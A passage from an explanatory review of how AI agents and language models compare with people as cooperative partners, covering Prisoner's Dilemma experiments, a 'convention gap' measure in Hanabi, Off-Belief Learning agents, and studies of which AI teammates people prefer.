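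Each model's figure comes from a single run of 100 rounds, while the human averages cover more than 90 people. The "changing partners" were one agent with no memory, and the model was only told that its opponent would change. So the exact rates mean little, but the gap between 28.5% and 88% or 100% is too large for these weaknesses to explain. The models are also small and old by current standards.

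Not all larger models cooperate more than people. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six models the conditions of an earlier human experiment, in which the chance δ of another round was 0, 0.5 or 0.75. Each player got 65 for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 100 and the cooperator 10.

| Chance of another round | People | Average of six models | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
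|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 33.3% | 100% | 31.2% | 3.1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 27.4% | 38.4% | 100% | 48.4% | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.75 | 37.6% | 37.8% | 98.7% | 36.6% | 4.3% | 0.8% |

In the last row, the models' average is within 0.2 points of people's, but this close match hides large differences between models. Claude 3.5 cooperated nearly always and DeepSeek-R1 almost never. GPT-4o came close to the human figure in that row but not in the others.

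People cooperated four times as often when the game was likely to continue, which is sensible. Cooperation can be sustained in this game once the chance of another round (δ) reaches (100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or about 0.54, by the grim trigger calculation. The models' average cooperation rate hardly changed. Wording also affected some models more than incentives did. Claude 3.5 cooperated 100% of the time when told that the chance of another round was 0, but only 37.5% of the time when told there would be exactly one round, although both describe the same game.

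Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen studies that compared language models with people in strategic games, and found that the models were consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium than people. In the review's only clear numerical comparison of cooperation, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, while people cooperated 37% of the time.

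The pattern is less consistent than it sounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is to defect, so a model that cooperates more than people moves away from it. A category that includes moves both toward and away from the equilibrium would fit almost any result. Teo argues that models reproduce textbook solutions, while people deviate from them because they can't do the full calculation. This fits o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which nearly always defected, but not the models that cooperated far more than people. Teo also relied largely on published abstracts, and two of the studies in his table had no human participants or human data for comparison.

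The review's more useful finding is that models did worse than people in coordination games, such as one where two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. One of the studies it lists, by Akata and colleagues, tested GPT-4 and other models on this game. Models had not yet reached the human standard in these games, whatever the aim. Newer models may do better.

### When the group matches and the individuals do not

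A model could reproduce a group's average behaviour without resembling anyone in it. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, using a large experiment in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In one network, a grid, everyone had four neighbours, and in the other, each person had between 2 and 16. The researchers put language models in the same positions, with the same payoffs.

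They tried nine open models, which cooperated at very different rates, and chose Meta's Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average was closest to people's. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and the two networks gave similar results. These are the shares of rounds in which players cooperated:

| Network | People, mean | Llama 4, mean | People, spread | Llama 4, spread |
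|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Grid, neighbours change | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, neighbours change | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

The spread is the standard deviation between players, in percentage points. Some people cooperated most of the time and others hardly ever, while most copies of the model cooperated at similar rates. The averages also differ by 4 to 9 points, even though the researchers had picked the closest of nine models. The model matches the shape of the curve better than its level.

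A simple baseline had every player cooperate at random, at the human average rate. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, these random players matched the distribution of individual people better than Llama 4 did, although the baseline was given the right average to begin with. Replacing a fifth of the model's copies with players who chose at random brought the spread closer to that of people in most cases, but not on the uneven network with fixed neighbours.

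People and the model differed most clearly in how they responded to their neighbours. People were more likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours had just done so, and how strongly they responded depended on whether they had cooperated themselves. The model often responded more strongly than people did. After defecting on the grid, it became less likely to cooperate as more neighbours cooperated, the opposite of what people did. Repeating the simulation 20 times gave nearly the same response curves.

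These differences might not matter for forecasting average cooperation in a similar experiment, but they would matter a lot for predicting what happens when the payoffs change, because that depends on how individuals respond. They also matter for training AI partners, because a pool of language-model "people" who all play alike would have the same weakness as a pool of self-play agents who all make onion soup.

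### Is it a failure to cooperate more than people?

If an AI is meant to predict people, cooperating more than they do is an error. For the other aims, whether it should play as people do depends on who plays with it and how they respond.

In the game that Gao and Raffo used, the average payoff per round is 1 + 2c, where c is the share of cooperative choices. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with changing partners, so they averaged 212.2 and 157 points over 100 rounds. Two copies of Qwen that always cooperate get the maximum of 300 each. If the aim is the best outcome for the players, the Qwen pair does as well as possible and people fall well short.

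The results are less simple when one player is a person. Suppose that people keep cooperating 28.5% of the time whatever their partner does, as they did with changing partners. These are the points per round:

| Partner | The person gets | The partner gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 1.57 | 1.57 | 3.14 |
| An AI that always cooperates | 3.72 | 0.86 | 4.57 |
| An AI that always defects | 0.72 | 1.86 | 2.57 |

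The AI that always cooperates is by far the best partner for the person it plays with, and it also produces the highest combined payoff. But if it plays on behalf of someone else, that person gets only 0.86, about half of what she would have got by playing as people do. An AI that cooperated as rarely as people do would represent her better, and one that always defected would be better still.

People would probably not keep cooperating at the same rate. Karpus and colleagues found that many people exploit a machine that has already cooperated. If everyone defected against the AI that always cooperates, people would get 4 points a round and the AI would get nothing. That is still more than two people get in total when they play each other, but less than the 6 that the person and the AI could share by cooperating.

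When the same two players meet repeatedly, an AI can do better by cooperating at first, as GPT-5.2 did, and stopping when its partner takes advantage. A person who wants to earn more then has a reason to cooperate, which she would not have with a model that cooperates in every round, like Qwen.

How often an AI cooperates after its partner has defected is a more useful measure of how good a partner it is than its overall cooperation rate. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured something close to this, but only to see whether the model resembled people. A designer who wants a good partner would instead use the human data to estimate how a person will react to each response the AI could make. This may require new data, because records of people playing each other may be a poor guide to how they will play with an AI. In another study in Teo's review, people in a number-guessing game chose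 lower numbers, closer to the equilibrium, when their opponents were language models.

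## What do scores hide about cooperation?

Two pairs can reach the same score in different ways. In the 2026 sample from hanab.live, pairs of people averaged 20.3 points under partial scoring. An AI agent that learned to take hints literally averages about 20.9 when paired with a copy of itself. The agent mostly plays cards it knows are safe. If hints carried only their literal meaning, 31% of people's plays would fail, but only 5% do. The score doesn't show this difference, or whether a player would want the same partner again.

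### The convention gap

Fukushima and colleagues measure the difference with what they call the convention gap. It is the average chance that the played cards would fail, judging only by the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, minus the share that did fail:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i$$

N is the number of plays, p̂ᵢ is the predicted chance that play i fails, and yᵢ is 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. A gap of 20 points means players failed 20 percentage points less often than the literal information predicts.

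Suppose a player knows from hints that her card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 could be played successfully. In her partner's hand and the discard pile, she sees one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3.

| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies she can see | Copies left | Would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
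| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 (on the stack) | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 (one on the stack) | 0 | – |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight remaining copies would succeed, so the card has a 5/8 chance of failing. This simple count works because she has learned nothing from the hints about the other cards in her hand. If a hint had identified one of those as a red 2, she could rule out a red 2 here, and the chance of failure would be 5/7. The full calculation therefore covers every hand she could be holding.

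Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choice of move depends on the hidden cards only through what the move openly reveals. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour meets this condition.
- The player acts only on the record of the game, meaning the moves and the cards she has seen. She gets no help from chat, from pauses or from having seen the same shuffle before.

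A fair shuffle makes any two deck orders equally likely before the game. If both orders fit everything the player has seen, she and her partner would have made the same moves with the same probability under either one, so the two are still equally likely when she plays her card. Her chance of failure is therefore the share of orders fitting what she has seen in which the card fails, which is p̂. Under these conditions, a bold player's riskier plays raise the predicted and observed failure rates equally, so they can't create a gap between the two.

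Real partners choose their hints with more care. If the partner in the example were nine times as likely to give those hints when the card was playable as when it wasn't, the odds of success would rise from 3:5 to 27:5. The card would then fail 5 times in 32, or 16%, and plays like this one would have a gap of about 47 points.

Simulations agree with the proof. With partners built to meet all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points over 2.06 million plays. When the partners instead hinted at playable cards, two of the same card-playing rules produced gaps between 1.2 and 15.5 points.

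### Human pairs, mixed pairs and rule-based pairs

Fukushima and colleagues calculated the gap for the 425 screened games from hanab.live, the human plays in Eger and colleagues' games between people and hand-written agents, and 4,900 simulated games between rule-based agents.

| Whose plays | Plays | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
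| People with an AI partner | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based agents with each other | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The 95% intervals, which allow for repeated players, run from 24.5 to 27.8 points for human pairs and from 15.0 to 17.8 for people with an AI. The sample leaves out abandoned games, but these had a gap of 28.5 points, so excluding them doesn't seem to have inflated the human figure.

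The near-zero gap for rule-based agents mostly reflects their caution. Eighty-two percent of their plays had no literal chance of failing, and four of the seven agents never took a risk. An agent that plays only cards that are certain to succeed has a gap of exactly zero, however informative its partner's hints are.

Human pairs gained most from cards that hints had pointed to exactly once. These made up 65% of their plays and failed 5.5% of the time, compared with a predicted 41.1%. Cards that no hint had pointed to failed 22.3% of the time instead of the predicted 68.5%, but they made up only 5% of plays.

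With an AI partner, plays of cards that no hint had pointed to failed 84.3% of the time, compared with the literal prediction of 72.2%. One plausible explanation is that people inferred a signal the AI had not sent.

Human pairs also failed less often than a player who always chooses the safest card on literal grounds. On the same turns, that card would have failed 15.6% of the time, although its predicted failure rate of 27.1% was lower than that of the cards people chose. People also weren't simply playing whatever their partner had pointed to last, which would have failed 26.7% of the time. They must have been using more specific information, such as the timing of a hint or which cards it left out.

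### More information in the hint, worse results

The average of 16.4 points for people playing with an AI combines results from three different AI partners. Outer tells the player something she doesn't yet know about a card, preferring playable cards. Intentional chooses an action for her and gives the hint most likely to get her to take it. Full does the same, and also treats her hints as requests to play or discard.

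| AI partner | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Gap (points) | Failures when people played a card right after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 7.6% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 8.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 30.8% |

By one measure, Outer's hints contained the most literal information, ruling out an average of 39% of the remaining possibilities for the person's whole hand, compared with about 36% for the other two agents. But only 43.5% of the cards that Outer pointed to were playable, compared with 57.4% for Full and 59.3% for Intentional. People seem to have read a hint as a suggestion to play the card, and that reading was often wrong with Outer.

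The software chose the AI partner at random for each game, and the difference also appears within individual participants. All 22 participants who played at least three games each with Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full, by 19.7 points on average. The order of Full and Intentional is less clear, because it reverses when every participant is weighted equally.

Score and gap also rank the three settings differently. Mixed pairs have the lowest strict score, at 7.2 points, compared with 10.7 for agent pairs and 18.5 for human pairs, but their gap is much closer to that of human pairs than to that of agent pairs. This can happen because people took more risks than the rule-based agents did, and those risks succeeded often enough to produce a gap but not often enough to keep the team alive. However, the mixed games used different agents from the simulated games, so the comparison doesn't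 show what happens when a person replaces an agent.

### Agents that learn to read more into hints

Fukushima and colleagues also applied the gap to agents trained with Off-Belief Learning (OBL), which leads the two-player AH2AC2 leaderboard. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method as a way to control how much an agent infers from its partner's moves.

Instead of learning what moves mean from its own copies, an OBL agent interprets all past moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had made them. It also assumes that from now on both players will follow the policy it is learning, π₁. The value of a position to player i is then:

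$$U_i=\sum_{h}P(h\mid o_i,\pi_0)\;S(h,\pi_1)$$

Here oᵢ is what the player has seen so far, and the sum runs over every complete game history h that fits it. P is the probability of that history if π₀ had made the past moves, and S is the expected score from that point if both players follow π₁. In Hanabi, a network trained on games played by π₀ predicts the player's hidden hand, and the agent learns from moves simulated with that hand instead of the real one.

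At level 1, π₀ moves at random. A random player's hint of "green" shows that the card is green and almost nothing else, so the agent learns to play with almost no conventions. It still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the information.

This makes a level 1 agent very different from a best response to a random partner. Hu and colleagues compared the two in an earlier version of the game with the cat, the dog and the light, in which Alice can also end the game for 1 point. When Alice was trained as a best response to a random Bob, she took the 1 point, since he would ignore anything she showed him. Level 1 agents removed the wall and earned 5. Self-play agents used the light and, when paired with agents from other training runs, won 10 points about half the time and lost 10 otherwise.

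Level 2 repeats the procedure with the level 1 agent as π₀. The level 2 agent assumes that earlier moves came from someone who shares useful facts and makes good moves. If its partner passes over a move that looks good, it infers that the partner probably knows of a problem with it. Each further level adds one more step of this reasoning. In theory the method has only one solution for a given π₀, so separate training runs should produce nearly the same agent. At level 1 they did, averaging 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play.

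The scores below are Hu and colleagues' averages. Fukushima and colleagues calculated the failure rates from 1,000 self-play games per level with the published agents.

| OBL level | Self-play score | Score with a clone of human play | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 13.56 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 16.03 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
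| 3 | 23.93 | 16.54 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 16.76 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | – | – | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

From level 2 to level 4, the self-play score rises by only 0.7 points because it is already close to 25, while the gap rises by 7.5 points. The agents' style of play is still changing after their score has nearly levelled off. Agents with equal self-play scores can also be very different partners. Other-play averages 24.14 with copies of itself, which matches level 4 within the margin of error. With the clone of human play, it averages 8.55, about half of level 4's score.

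Part of the rise in the gap comes from riskier choices. The gap can't be larger than the predicted failure rate, and dividing the gap by that rate gives the share of the literal risk that players avoided. This share is 20% at level 1, about 80% at level 2 and about 90% from level 3 upwards, so players at later levels take more risks without getting much better at avoiding failure. Pairs of people avoided 83%, people paired with Full 63%, and people paired with Outer 15%.

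### What a gap cannot prove

If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside help, a gap that persists over many games proves that the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content, but not that the two players share a convention or that the player understood anything. A simple program that always plays the card its partner hinted at reached the 15.5 points mentioned above only because the partner hinted at playable cards. On hanab.live, players may also have used chat or noticed how long a partner hesitated, and the game records can't rule this out.

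A larger gap does not mean better play. Full had a gap of 16.9 points on its own plays and failed 15.4% of the time. Intentional almost never played a card that could fail, so its gap was zero and it hardly ever failed. Of the three agents, people also had the highest strict score with Intentional, 12.1, compared with 2.9 with Outer.

A gap near zero can hide a large effect on some cards that is offset by the others. When a level 1 OBL agent played with a level 5 agent, the gap for its own plays was 0.1 points. But its failure rate was 19.5 points higher than predicted on cards that had received no hints, and slightly lower than predicted on the rest. It is better to report the gap separately by the number of hints a card has received.

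The evidence about people with AI partners is also old and narrow. Eger and colleagues' 2017 study used three hand-written agents from a single project, and none of the games pairs a person with a trained agent such as OBL. The human pairs come from a website where players learn conventions, so part of the difference between 26.2 and 16.4 points may reflect the players rather than their partners. The differences between the three agents within the 2017 data are much more reliable.

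### Good scores with a disliked partner

The score gap doesn't measure what people think of their partner. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a hand-written program that follows common human conventions. The order varied, and participants didn't know which agent was which. The researchers expected people to prefer the other-play agent because its training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners.

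Scores with SmartBot and other-play did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and thought it the better Hanabi player. Mental effort was the only comparison without a clear winner. Comments from some participants suggest they found other-play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

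A study of 29 people could easily miss a moderate difference in score, so "same score, different preference" is a little too neat. Individual results make the point better. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with other-play, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. Their total scores over three games were:

| Participant | With other-play | With SmartBot |
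|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 28 |
| B | 68 | 48 |
| C | 70 | 35 |

Two of the three players scored at least twice as many points with the partner they rejected. All three rated themselves as experienced. Across the study, the 19 experts rated other-play much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with a partner they can't predict.

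### How well do scores predict preferences?

The same researchers then looked for measurements of an agent that predict how people rate it. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played with two of eight agents, again without knowing which. The eight were a random agent, two rule-based programs, two agents trained to cope with unfamiliar partners (using other-play and a related method called Any-Play), and levels 1, 2 and 4 of OBL. Participants played four games with each agent, the first as practice, and earned $5 plus $1 for each point of their average score.

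After each set of games, participants said how much they agreed with statements such as "I understand the bot's intentions" and "The bot is predictable". The researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35 and correlated it with measurements of the agents. Because the random agent is an outlier on many of these measurements, they also give the correlations without it.

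| Measurement | Correlation, all agents | Correlation, without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the human participant | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with agents from other runs of the same method (trained agents only) | – | 0.23 |
| Score with unrelated AI agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the agent's moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
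| How closely each move depends on the partner's last one (curved fit) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How often the agent discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

The team's score accounts for about 12% of the variation in ratings (0.35²), or 4% without the random agent. Siu and colleagues stress that an agent's results with other AI agents predicted its rating better than the team's score did. This is not very surprising, because a score from three games depends a lot on the luck of the shuffle, which weakens any correlation, while an agent's self-play score is a stable average over many games. Without the random agent, the self-play score was a slightly worse predictor than the team's score.

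Each AI-only measurement also has only one value per agent, so the right-hand column compares at most seven agents, three of them levels of OBL. People liked the OBL agents, so anything that sets OBL apart from the others will correlate with high ratings, whether or not people care about it. Much of the variation in ratings must also come from differences between raters, which no property of the agent can predict. A measurement could therefore rank the agents correctly and still have a low correlation with the ratings.

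The comparison of scores with unrelated agents holds up better. Other-play and Any-Play did best with a varied pool of AI partners, averaging 16.4 and 16.1, while the OBL agents averaged 12.5 to 14.8. But people scored lower with both than with the OBL agents, and also rated them lower. Good results with the AI pool therefore did not carry over to people, although a different pool might have changed the order. The high ratings for OBL also show that people don't dislike trained agents in general, which the 2021 study had left open.

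Participants could also press a button whenever they thought their partner's last move was questionable. Of the presses after the AI played a card, 43% followed a card that was sure to fail given the information the AI had. Of the presses after a discard, 13% followed the discard of a card known to be playable. People notice such blunders, but most presses followed moves that were not provably bad, so an agent that avoids only obvious errors would still often look unreasonable.

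Siu and colleagues estimate that the rating falls by 9 points for each extra percentage point of known-playable cards discarded. That figure is an extrapolation, because only the random agent made this mistake more than about 0.5% of the time.

When one partner scores far higher than the others, it can also be the one people prefer. In a test with 66 people and three AI partners, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports average scores of 476, 370 and 356. The highest-scoring partner was the first choice of 48 participants. The other two partners' scores differed by less than their margins of error, and the lower-scoring one got slightly more first choices, 10 against 8. People may prefer the higher-scoring partner when the difference is large enough to notice, and choose for other reasons when it isn't.

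### What to measure besides the score

Neither of the Siu studies included a human partner, so a rating of 20 out of 35 has no reference point. It could be poor, or it could be what people would give a stranger from the same subject pool. It is also unknown how often people would press the button for questionable moves when playing with another person.

A human reference for Hanabi should therefore include ratings of human partners, collected with the same questions as for the AI. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* offers two suitable scales with matching versions for human and AI partners, validated with 409 people across three studies. One covers how cooperative the partner seemed in a single task, including whether it made its intentions clear and behaved reliably. The other covers the sense of being a team, including the person's own contribution. Tests of new agents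 have also begun to include ratings of human teammates. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), people in teams of three rated both their human teammate and the AI for fluency, trust, satisfaction and balance of work.

It would also help to ask each participant which partner she would choose for another game, with a human among the options. A direct choice avoids the problem that some people give high marks to everyone. The choice should be blind, as in the 2022 Hanabi experiment, or the answers will partly reflect what people think of machines.

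Researchers can calculate the convention gap from the game records, without a questionnaire or extra games. They should publish the predicted and observed failure rates with it, split by the number of hints, because the gap alone doesn't distinguish a cautious pair from one that misreads its hints. Each game has about 21 scored plays but only one final score, so researchers may need fewer games to tell two partners apart with the gap than with the score.

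The gap does not transfer directly to Overcooked, where the cooks send no hints and see the whole kitchen. The nearest equivalent might be how often one cook gets in the other's way, or how evenly they divide the work. Both measures would need their own human baseline, since two people in a small kitchen also collide.
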